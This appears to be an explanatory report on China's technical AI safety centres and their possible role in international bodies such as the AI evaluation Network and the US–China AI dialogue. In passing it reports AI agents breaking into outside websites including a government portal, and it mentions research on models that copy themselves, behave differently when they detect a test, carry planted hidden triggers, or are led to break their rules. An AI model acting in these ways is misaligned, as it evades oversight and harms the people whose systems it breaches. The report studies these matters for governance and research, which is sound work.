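# Chinese technical AI safety centres and international AI governance bodies: who they are and how they could take part

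## The international bodies and China's place in them

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States launched the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union formed a network to compare their methods. China is not a member, but several Chinese universities and state-backed laboratories do technical AI safety research. This research uses testing, training methods or the study of a model's inner workings to measure or reduce the harm AI systems can do. Anyone who wants to bring those centres into a multinational body without the Chinese government first needs to know which bodies exist and which of them it already belongs to.

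### The institutes and their Network

An institute's main task is evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might give a model a series of hacking problems and count how many it solves. Institutes also do research, help develop technical standards and work with their counterparts abroad. Not all have "safety" in their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the French one is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

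Their common body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the group, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. Members dropped that name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government described the Network's purpose as a shared scientific understanding of how to measure what advanced AI can do, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

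Governments need to agree on this because a score depends a good deal on the tester. Two institutes can ask the same model the same questions and get different results if one allows more attempts or longer answers, or marks more strictly.

The Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside a large machine-learning conference, dealt with that problem. Industry leaders and civil society organisations also attended, and the meeting coincided with the completion of the Network's first best-practice guidance. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule), keep settings and scoring comparable, keep logs, and find faults in a test. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model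 to perform as well as it can. A model that fails a dangerous task when given one poor prompt may succeed after twenty better ones, so an evaluator who stops after the first could wrongly report that the model is harmless.

Three members published shorter papers on open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than just the model inside them, and the French institute wrote about what to test first when time and computing power are short. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods, but withhold test sets on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, and details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. That exception matters for any outsider who wants to take part, because members are least willing to share some of the most useful test material.

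The guidance is public, and the Network wrote it for third-party evaluators, so a laboratory in Shanghai can follow it without permission. But non-members have no part in writing the next guidance or in the joint tests that members run. Members plan to focus next on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

### China at the summits and outside the Network

The Chinese government has attended the international AI summits since the first one, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. A vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics there, and China signed the closing declaration, whose signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on the safety of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Some people had fiercely opposed inviting China, according to *What do we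 know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

Chinese representatives also attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed a set of voluntary safety commitments. At the same summit, a group of governments that did not include China promised to create a network of safety institutes. When the Network met in San Francisco that November, individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, though China was not a member. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign.

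It is unclear why China stayed outside the Network. China had announced no national institute when the Network began, and DigiChina's analysts thought this explained its absence at least in part. They also reported three guesses that observers had made in private: that Chinese bureaucracy had moved too slowly to set up an institute, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, and that Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

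That explanation has been weaker since February 2025, when a coalition of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes and said it would represent China in work with them. The Network listed the same ten members in December 2025 and again in 2026. The public record does not show why China is still not a member. China may not have asked to join, the members may not have wanted it to, or CnAISDA may not be the kind of body they would accept.

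### Where the Chinese government does take part

In July 2026 China set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body outside the UN system, in Shanghai with 29 member states. The business news outlet Caixin Global named Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among them; none of those eight belongs to the Network. In a speech summarised by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. His practical offers were mostly about development: 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI with regional blocs such as the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

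Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, called WAICO a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the Shanghai conference, she added that she would not believe it was gaining ground until a broader range of countries had signed. States join WAICO by signing an agreement, so membership gives the Chinese government a seat but does not give a Chinese laboratory a way to work with the institutes in London or Singapore.

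The UN General Assembly created two newer bodies by resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and other interested parties, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. China takes part in the Dialogue as a UN member state. No government has a seat on the panel, though every member state has a vote in the Assembly, which appoints the experts.

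Direct talks with the United States have gone less smoothly. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted an end to export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Later that year the two governments agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for two years, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

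President Trump's visit to China in May 2026 revived the idea. He and Xi agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, thought talks could start within four to eight weeks. In September the two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations, as Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, the leaders formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' wording, which differs slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, and promised the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and wrote "in November".

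No session was announced in October. On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that he still expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such testing is also the Network's subject. A serious exchange on it would need people who test models professionally, and the Chinese side had none in Geneva.

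Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

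On the same day, Bessent made the more specific claim that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included that agreement, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate meeting or whether the governments count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. It is also not publicly known what counts as an incident for the incident channel or who staffs each end, two questions the investor Stephen Wu raised in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

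### Taking part without the state

Participation without government membership means that an institution or a person takes part in a body's work while the state neither signs nor votes. The San Francisco meeting fits this definition because Chinese experts joined some of the discussions although China was not a member. Zhipu AI's signature in Seoul is a corporate example. Bletchley does not fit, because the academics travelled in a vice minister's delegation and China signed the declaration. The definition does not address how much influence the government has over the participant, and DigiChina observed that all the institutions in CnAISDA are subject to state supervision.

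Diplomats also classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 is between officials, Track 1.5 brings together officials and private experts, and Track 2 is for private experts only. The US–China dialogue is Track 1. If the Network's government institutes invited researchers from a Chinese university to a working session, that would be Track 1.5, whatever the organisers called it. The labels are harder to apply to retired officials. Fu Ying, who urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. A retired official formally counts as a private expert, but foreign participants may reasonably wonder whether she is also passing on a message from the government.

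The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and appears in the terms for "AI safety institute", "national security" and "cybersecurity". A centre with "AI safety" in its English name may therefore work on models that escape human control, on protecting computer networks, or on both, and the only way to tell is to look at its research. Chinese policy thinking on AI *anquan* is older than the international AI safety community in its present form. CAICT, a government think tank and a member of CnAISDA, published a framework for AI *anquan* in 2018.

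The word "control" has the same difficulty. Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, noted in DigiChina's collection that Xi's July speech contained his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. But she warned that "controllable", a standard term in Chinese AI policy, can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment (how well a model's aims match those of its makers) in the way that foreign safety researchers do.

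### Why some want Chinese centres in the room and others do not

The first argument for contact is that the harm crosses borders. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic damage anywhere, and that Chinese models would soon match the American ones that were already finding software flaws experts had missed for decades. The German Marshall Fund's *Prospects for US-China Cooperation to Reduce AI Risks* makes a similar point and includes cyberattacks, biological threats and unintended escalation among the shared dangers.

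Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, also warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This is plausible, since OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that its agents had broken into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. According to aisafetychina, Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes narrower work instead, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation. A government needs its country's technical centres for such work.

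Opponents doubt that Beijing shares the goals of such talks. Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and that Washington should combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. The Geneva talks give this argument some support. Bessent, who favours the dialogue, also holds that America's technological lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On that view, anything that helps Chinese developers catch up carries some safety risk. Evaluation work carries risks too, because a method for eliciting a model's full capabilities is useful to the people building the next one, and a good test set on bioweapons is dangerous if malicious people obtain it.

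The other objection is that giving a Chinese centre a place beside the British and Japanese institutes could lend legitimacy to the Chinese government. That government is building rival institutions in Shanghai and may mean something different by "safety" and "control".

Most of this argument is about talks between governments and applies only partly to laboratories. A university group that compares test results with a foreign institute has no export controls to trade away, so the charge of bad faith in bargaining does not obviously apply to it. The worry about leaking useful methods applies more strongly, because researchers exchange methods, which diplomats mostly don't do. The case for contact is also incomplete, because even if a risk is shared, a particular Chinese centre may not know anything about it that others need. That depends on the quality of the centre's research.

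Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual exchange on incident reporting and on methods of evaluating models. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined.

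## Finding the centres that do technical safety research

The exchange of evaluation methods that Cai describes would need people on the Chinese side who test models themselves. Membership of CnAISDA is only a rough guide to who they are, because the coalition includes think tanks as well as laboratories. A better list starts with published papers and the institutions where their authors work. The next steps are to confirm each institution on its own website and to separate the centres that run experiments from those that study policy. Each step misses some candidates, which the compiler has to find in other ways.

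### Start from papers and their authors

Papers are better evidence of a centre's research than its name, because they show who did the work. In computer science, the senior researchers who guided a project usually come last in the list of authors. Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that publishes the aisafetychina newsletter, used that convention to find research groups for *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Its staff collected papers on frontier AI safety from April 2023 to May 2024 that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, and noted the last two or three names on each. They counted a group as "key" if at least one of its researchers was among those names on at least three papers. Eleven groups qualified, most of them in universities in Beijing and Shanghai and a few in companies or state-backed laboratories.

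The same method works for a new search. The searcher records the last few authors listed on each relevant paper from the past year, all their affiliations and the Chinese names of the institutions, then sorts the list first by person and then by institution. A professor who appears three times probably has a team, but a large university will appear often even if nobody there works steadily on safety.

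Concordia found nearly 15 papers a month in the six months before its spring 2024 report, up from an average of six in the previous seven months. By mid-2026 the figure was 50 to 60 a month, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in which the host, Nathan Labenz, describes a two-week visit and draws on Concordia's online database. Output grew three- or fourfold in about two years, if Concordia's rules for counting papers stayed the same. Labenz says it has grown more than tenfold since 2023, but he starts from "a couple" of papers a month, which is lower than Concordia's own figure for that year. He also asked two chatbots to estimate the output of the English-speaking countries, and their answers ranged from 50 to a few hundred papers a month. The lower end of that range would make the two fields about equal, so the estimates are too imprecise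 to compare them.

All these numbers depend on what Concordia chose to include. Its 2024 report counted only research on large general-purpose models and on AI models for science. It left out military AI and most computer security, such as protecting a model's files from theft. Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, looked scarce in the data partly because much of that research uses smaller models, so anyone looking for interpretability partners should run a separate search without the limit on model size.

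Such a list also goes out of date quickly. Between its October 2023 and May 2024 editions, Concordia dropped five of 13 groups because they had published too little, merged two others and added four. The current edition, *State of AI Safety in China* (2026), by Gabriel Wagner, Erik Lindblad, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, covers July 2025 to June 2026. Concordia released it on July 14, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter, with an interactive website where users can browse the papers and research groups. That website is the quickest place to start a list today.

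Paper counts are a weak measure of quality, so Concordia tried to assess it by looking at career honours. It found that eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety author who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award, or who ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. Concordia called these measures incomplete and lagging. They also cover a researcher's whole career, most of which may have nothing to do with safety.

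Paper counts also do not show how many people work at a centre, whether it may work with foreigners, or whether the work took place in China. ByteDance's Responsible AI team was one of the 11 key groups, but Concordia left ByteDance off its map of Chinese research cities because the relevant researchers were in the United States. A foreign body seeking those researchers would have had to look there rather than in Beijing.

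Some work never becomes a paper, and new centres have published nothing yet. Conference programmes and Chinese-language news are the best way to find both. At an event around the July 2026 World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, Labenz saw a talk on isolating hazardous abilities in separate parts of a model so that its makers could switch them off. His team later searched in English and Chinese and found no written version. Testing for companies or ministries often stays private too. TMTPost's *华中科技大学与阿里巴巴联合成立AI前沿安全研究中心* reports that Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba signed an agreement on November 18, 2026 for a joint centre on AI attack, defence and frontier security. The centre starts with nine projects, including work on attacks on large models and the security of AI agents.

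### Confirm each centre on its own website

An institution's own page should confirm that the centre exists, which body it belongs to and who leads it. Searching for the Chinese name is more reliable because the English names vary, and someone who uses only those could list one centre twice or fail to recognise it. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) calls the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) the "Beijing Zhiyuan Artificial Intelligence Research Institute". *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*, a page from Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, also calls the laboratory the "Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment". The Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an official account of CnAISDA's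 Paris event, reverses "safety" and "development" in CnAISDA's name.

English pages are often missing as well. Tsinghua University's AI safety hub opened in mid-July 2026, and Labenz, who attended the ceremony, could find no English coverage of it. The university's Chinese news page has an entry on the event, dated July 21, with the hub's official name, 清智人工智能安全枢纽 (Qingzhi AI Safety Hub). According to the entry, an international academic symposium accompanied the launch.

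An official page may also leave out a researcher's other jobs. Dong Yinpeng is an assistant professor at Tsinghua's College of AI, but Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* introduces him as chief scientist of Fangcun AI, a company that offers third-party AI safety services. Before inviting him, a multinational body would need to ask whether he would come as an academic or for the company, since Tsinghua and Fangcun might have different rules on sharing results.

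Zeng Yi's many posts make centres harder to count. The website of his research group, BrainCog, lists him as director of a laboratory on brain-inspired AI and founding director of a centre on AI ethics and governance, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. It also lists two other posts. Liu Chao Lab describes him as director of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, and China Daily (2025) reports that he co-chairs the AI committee of the World Internet Conference. A search of institutional websites could count these posts as four or five separate centres. Comparing the centres' staff lists and the names on their papers is the way to check whether they are separate.

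### Separate technical centres from policy centres

A reader can identify a centre that does technical safety research by checking whether it has recently released an experiment, a benchmark or a testing tool that its own staff made. Two Tsinghua institutes that foreigners interested in AI safety are likely to meet early would not pass this test. The Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) studies policy and runs an annual forum for Chinese and foreign experts. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), where Xiao Qian works, concentrates on security and diplomacy. According to CISS, it has held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. CISS (2026) reported that its seminar of July 1, 2026 dealt with the governance of military AI and included participants from bodies such as China's Academy of Military Sciences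 and the UN's disarmament research institute.

These institutes are easy to mistake for technical ones. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), CnAISDA organised a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on July 18, 2026, on evaluation and standards for frontier AI safety. The hosts included CISS and Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which is a scientific institute. A reader could not tell from the title and the list of hosts which of the two could run a test. One of I-AIIG's vice deans is also deputy director of CISS, according to I-AIIG's leadership page. Either I-AIIG or CISS could be a good host or adviser, but a joint experiment would need a different partner.

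The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, sorted Chinese institutions by function before CnAISDA existed. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* compares government-linked institutions with the work of the British and American institutes and recommends five as the most promising:

- the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for evaluations
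- Shanghai AI Laboratory, for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation
- TC260, a committee of China's national standards body, for safety standards
- I-AIIG, for international cooperation
- BAAI, also for international cooperation

This classification is more useful than a single ranking because a body that wants help with a standard needs different people from one that wants to compare test results. But it is getting old. IAPS valued BAAI mainly for bringing scientists together, and BAAI has since launched a technical safety platform with several partners. IAPS also covered only institutions with government links, so it would have missed private organisations.

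The double meaning of *anquan* also complicates this step. IAPS found that CAICT's testing platform covers gender bias and violent content, but also "public order and morality". TC260's test standard for generative AI includes political control over what a model produces. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further, arguing that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies, and that the Communist Party's goals constrain individual scientists and companies. Even if that is right, a particular experiment may still be useful, because the same laboratory may do both kinds of work. One Shanghai AI Laboratory benchmark tests whether models reflect Chinese values such as harmony, while another asks about biological weapons and cyberattacks. It therefore makes sense to sort projects rather than laboratories, so that a foreign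 body can join one project without joining the other.

### Tsinghua University

Tsinghua, in Beijing, has more of the candidates than any other institution covered here, spread over several departments. The best-known name is Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He is dean of both the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences (IIIS) and the College of AI.

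Yao is also the university's main link to foreign safety researchers. With Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Yaqin, he started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between mostly Chinese and Western scientists. The first took place in October 2023 and the fifth in London in 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The same account mentions a meeting between College of AI experts and delegates from the Safe AI Forum, which helps run the dialogues.

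IIIS covers much more than AI. For example, the news page that lists the Qingzhi hub also reports a quantum optics result from an IIIS team. An IIIS affiliation is therefore weak evidence that someone works on AI safety. Much of the institute's visible role in the field comes from Yao and the meetings it hosts.

The College of AI is a better place to look for experiments. Tsinghua University set it up in April 2024 to do basic research and train students. Its news page features a paper on the safety of large models that earned an oral presentation at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, which few papers do. Tsinghua describes the paper as moving from "shallow alignment" to "deliberate consideration". The college was only weeks old when Concordia's 2024 report appeared, so readers cannot use that report to judge it.

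Several older Tsinghua groups belong to neither unit. One is Huang Minlie's Conversational AI group, which Concordia counted together with the university's Foundation Model Research Center because he led the safety work at both. The center came out of Tsinghua's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua Launches Foundation Model Research Center*. The Natural Language Processing Lab was also on the 2024 list. The Statistical AI and Learning Group worked with the company RealAI on images that trick chatbots, and built a method for making multi-agent AI systems break their rules. An invitation addressed to the university as a whole might not reach any of these groups.

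According to Labenz, the Qingzhi hub is part of the College of AI and has a founding board of five, including a European professor who is moving to Tsinghua to help lead it. Speakers at the launch said they wanted it to resemble Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI, where researchers from different organisations work side by side. They planned to host foreign researchers in Beijing for residencies and to pay for their own students to visit hubs abroad. They had counted about 16 such hubs worldwide.

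Labenz was impressed, and he noted that the Chinese speakers named the UK AI Security Institute and several Western research groups as models for their own work. But he was describing a launch day, when organisers naturally talk about their hopes, and the hub has no record yet of residencies or research under its own name. It is still an unusually easy first contact for a multinational body, because hosting foreign researchers is one of the hub's purposes. Sending one researcher for a few months would be a cheap way to learn whether it works as promised.

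### The state-backed laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory is a government-backed research institution led by Zhou Bowen, its director and chief scientist. IAPS described the laboratory's main aim as supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical advances, with safety as one line of work. The laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, and has published benchmarks on dangerous knowledge and human values.

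Zhou has been more outspoken about safety than that aim suggests. In a 2024 speech he proposed a "45-degree" rule, under which a model's safety should improve as fast as its abilities. He is also the senior author of a 2025 paper on AI systems that resist attack and recover from failure, which cites a Western research programme on guaranteed safety in its opening paragraph. IAPS saw few examples of foreign engagement when it wrote its comparison, but the laboratory has since helped host the July 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. On paper, the laboratory is the closest match to a foreign institute's testing staff. It also develops models, so the worry about handing useful methods to developers is more pressing here than at a small university group.

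BAAI, in Beijing, also combines model development with safety work and has government backing. IAPS noted that two senior BAAI figures, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, had expressed concern about extreme risks. It also noted that BAAI's yearly conference had included talks by foreign safety researchers such as Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna. BAAI was closely involved in the early IDAIS meetings.

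In May 2026 BAAI and its partners launched FlagSafe, a platform that collects research projects on the security of large models. The work covers attacks on models ("red team"), defences against attacks ("blue team") and study of what happens inside a model ("white box"). Taibo names six of the partners:

- Peking University
- Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications
- Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, often called Beihang
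- Shanghai Jiao Tong University
- the Institute of Information Engineering at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Institute of Computing Technology, also at the Academy

FlagSafe is a consortium, so BAAI may know less about a given project than the partner that did it. A foreign body interested in a tool should ask which institution made it and who maintains it. It will also need the full list of partners, because legal checks abroad apply to each institution separately.

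The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation, leads the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment together with Peking University and Beijing Normal University. "Superalignment" means keeping AI systems in line with human aims once they are more capable than people. Liu Chao, a professor at Beijing Normal University, is a deputy director of the laboratory. The city of Beijing presented the laboratory at the Zhongguancun Forum, a large technology conference, as a member of a new group of organisations working on AI safety governance.

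Zeng Yi works at the same Institute of Automation and heads the separate Beijing institute, whose name Liu Chao Lab translates as the Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance. He has many foreign contacts. In October 2025 he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge chaired the opening of AIR Net, an international network of researchers on AI development and governance. The Alliance of International Science Organizations supports the network, according to Liu Chao Lab's *Professor Chao Liu Joins the International Research Network on AI Development*. In June 2025 Zeng chaired a Beijing seminar where more than 20 experts discussed a joint study on frameworks for global AI safety, China Daily reported. Most of this work is on governance. Anyone who wants Zeng as a technical partner should start with his laboratory's papers and check which of his organisations employs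 his co-authors.

Yao also leads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute whose best-documented work on AI safety is organising meetings. It ran CnAISDA's side event at the Paris summit with I-AIIG in February 2025, and co-hosted the Shanghai IDAIS meeting with Shanghai AI Laboratory five months later. These meetings make it a good route to senior Chinese scientists. A foreign body that wanted a joint evaluation would first have to find out whether any team there tests models.

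### Groups at Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong

At these three universities, safety research usually happens in individual professors' groups. Yang Yaodong at Peking University works on alignment. One of his methods has a weaker model correct a stronger model's answers, which could matter if future models become too capable for people to check. Peking's Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab was also on Concordia's 2024 list, though its name doesn't mention safety. Its researchers found signals inside language models that tracked what different characters in a story believed. Other Peking researchers worked with the company behind WeChat and planted hidden triggers in AI agents that shop online or use software tools.

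Fudan University in Shanghai has a strong language-processing group that has studied hidden marks for identifying AI text, ways to make models forget unwanted material, and the safety of agents that use tools. Fudan researchers outside that group wrote two papers that Labenz discusses, one on AI systems that copy themselves and the other on models that behave differently when they detect a test. These subjects are closest to the Network's plans for testing agents, so a foreign body that contacted only the better-known language group would miss the most relevant people.

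Shanghai Jiao Tong University had two groups on the 2024 list, one on generative AI and one called the AI Security Lab. A professor from the lab joined an international team that studied what could go wrong when AI agents carry out scientific work and suggested safeguards. This is a small example of the cooperation this search is meant to find. Researchers elsewhere in China have also continued to study dangerous uses of science. For example, AI Safety in China has covered work on making protein-design models safer.

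Foreign safety researchers may find the people at these universities less familiar than their papers. Much of the Western field developed in independent non-profit organisations, while most of the work in China happens in universities. Labenz asked a professor who had written many safety papers whether colleagues talked over lunch about how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. The professor was surprised that Americans did that, and said colleagues avoided *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario of rapid AI progress, because it was "too political". A first letter about a specific test or dataset is therefore more likely to get an answer than one about the fate of humanity or relations between China and the United States.

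### CAICT and Concordia AI

CAICT is a think tank inside China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that also tests models. For its 2026 evaluations, it invited Chinese companies to register, tested their systems in June and July, and offered certificates and published results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It probably also ran the tests of coding models that AI Safety in China attributes to a major state-affiliated think tank. Most of those models lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank accepts that people could lose control of very advanced AI, but gives the risk medium-to-low priority because it considers such a loss unlikely in the near term.

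No university group can match CAICT's influence on companies. It leads an industry alliance that persuaded 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, to sign safety commitments in December 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Wei Kai of CAICT is also a vice-chair of a standards group under Zhou Bowen, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT is a good contact for anyone who wants to know how Chinese companies test their models in practice. But it belongs to a ministry, so inviting it is close to inviting the government, and a body that wants to avoid that can't treat it like any other laboratory.

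Concordia AI, which is neither a university centre nor a state laboratory, publishes research on Chinese AI safety and runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform compares the abilities and safety of 47 frontier models, with tests on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia launched its second version on July 19, 2026. This work makes Concordia a technical centre by the test above, though it also does a good deal of policy work and organises events. Its 2026 forum in Shanghai brought together Yoshua Bengio, Zhou Bowen and the UN official Amandeep Singh Gill, among others.

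Concordia has stronger foreign links than most. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by experts from many countries. Concordia publishes in English, knows the Chinese groups and can explain each side's habits to the other. But many foreigners learn about the Chinese field mainly from Concordia, which is a candidate for the same invitations as the groups it lists. This is not evidence of bias, and its 2024 rules are public, but it is wise to check a sample of its entries against the papers and to ask someone with no stake which groups are missing.

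### A first working list

The contacts below are suggestions based on people's published roles. If no one stands out, a relevant paper's senior author is a better contact than a general office.

| Centre | Kind | Main research lines | Best first contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIIS, Tsinghua | University institute, much broader than AI | Computer science and physics; hosts safety meetings | Andrew Yao's office |
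| College of AI, Tsinghua | Technical centre | Safety training and robustness of large models | Senior author of a relevant paper, such as Dong Yinpeng |
| Qingzhi AI Safety Hub, Tsinghua | New research hub | Residencies and exchanges; no research record yet | Whoever runs its residencies |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed technical centre that also builds models | Evaluation, benchmarks, resilient AI systems | Zhou Bowen's office or a benchmark's authors |
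| BAAI and FlagSafe | State-backed laboratory leading a consortium | Attacks, defences, study of model internals | The partner that made the tool in question |
| Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment | Joint laboratory under the Institute of Automation | Safety of advanced AI, superalignment | Liu Chao, a deputy director |
| Zeng Yi's Beijing institute | Mixed, with much governance work | Safety governance; technical work needs checking | Zeng Yi |
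| Peking University groups | Technical groups | Alignment, hidden triggers, model internals | Yang Yaodong for alignment |
| Fudan University groups | Technical groups | Tool-using agents, self-copying, behaviour under test | Senior authors of the agent papers |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University groups | Technical groups | Generative AI, risks of AI agents in science | The AI Security Lab |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute, mainly a host in this field | Meetings of senior scientists | Its IDAIS organisers |
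| CAICT | State testing body and think tank | Tests of company models, certificates | Wei Kai |
| Concordia AI | Independent organisation, technical and policy | Risk monitoring, research on the Chinese field | Kwan Yee Ng or Brian Tse |

The table does not list size because headcounts for safety work are hard to find, and a laboratory's total headcount would be misleading. One of the first things to ask is how many people work on safety for most of the week.

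### Who pays for the work

Funding for safety research is harder to trace than papers. Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI have government backing, but both also do a lot of other work, so their total budgets would not show how much they spend on safety. The new centre at Huazhong partners with Alibaba, and some university groups write papers with companies. Any of these arrangements can affect which results a group may publish and who must agree before it shares them.

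The Qingzhi hub may be an exception to the usual pattern. Labenz understood from the launch that its money came from neither the government nor the university, and he guessed that it was philanthropic, though he was unsure of the details. If he is right, the hub matters beyond Tsinghua, because China has had little of the private giving that built much of the American field. A foreign institute would need to know who the donors are before sending anyone there, to comply with its conflict-of-interest rules and because a private donor can withdraw quickly.

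Concordia AI reported in 2024 that Chinese experts had discussed setting a minimum share of spending for AI safety research. This was a proposal, not a measure of what the government or companies spend now. Concordia AI covered safety funding again in its newsletter of October 15, 2026. The acknowledgements in a particular partner's papers are often more informative about its funding, since researchers usually name their grants there.

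## Judging the quality of their research

A centre can publish often and employ famous scientists and still produce little that a foreign institute could use. The only way to find out is to read some of its papers closely. Most of the relevant papers report evaluations, and an assessor can ask five questions about each one:

- Which harm does the test measure? Exam questions about viruses show what a model knows, which is different from whether it could help someone in a laboratory.
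- Which models did the researchers test, and when? Developers replace their models every few months, so a finding can be sound and still be out of date.
- What is the comparison? A score of 60% means little unless the reader knows how older models or human experts did.
- Who grades the answers? Some tests have an answer key. Others need a person or a second AI model to decide whether a reply was harmful, and that judge may make mistakes or follow local rules about what counts as harm.
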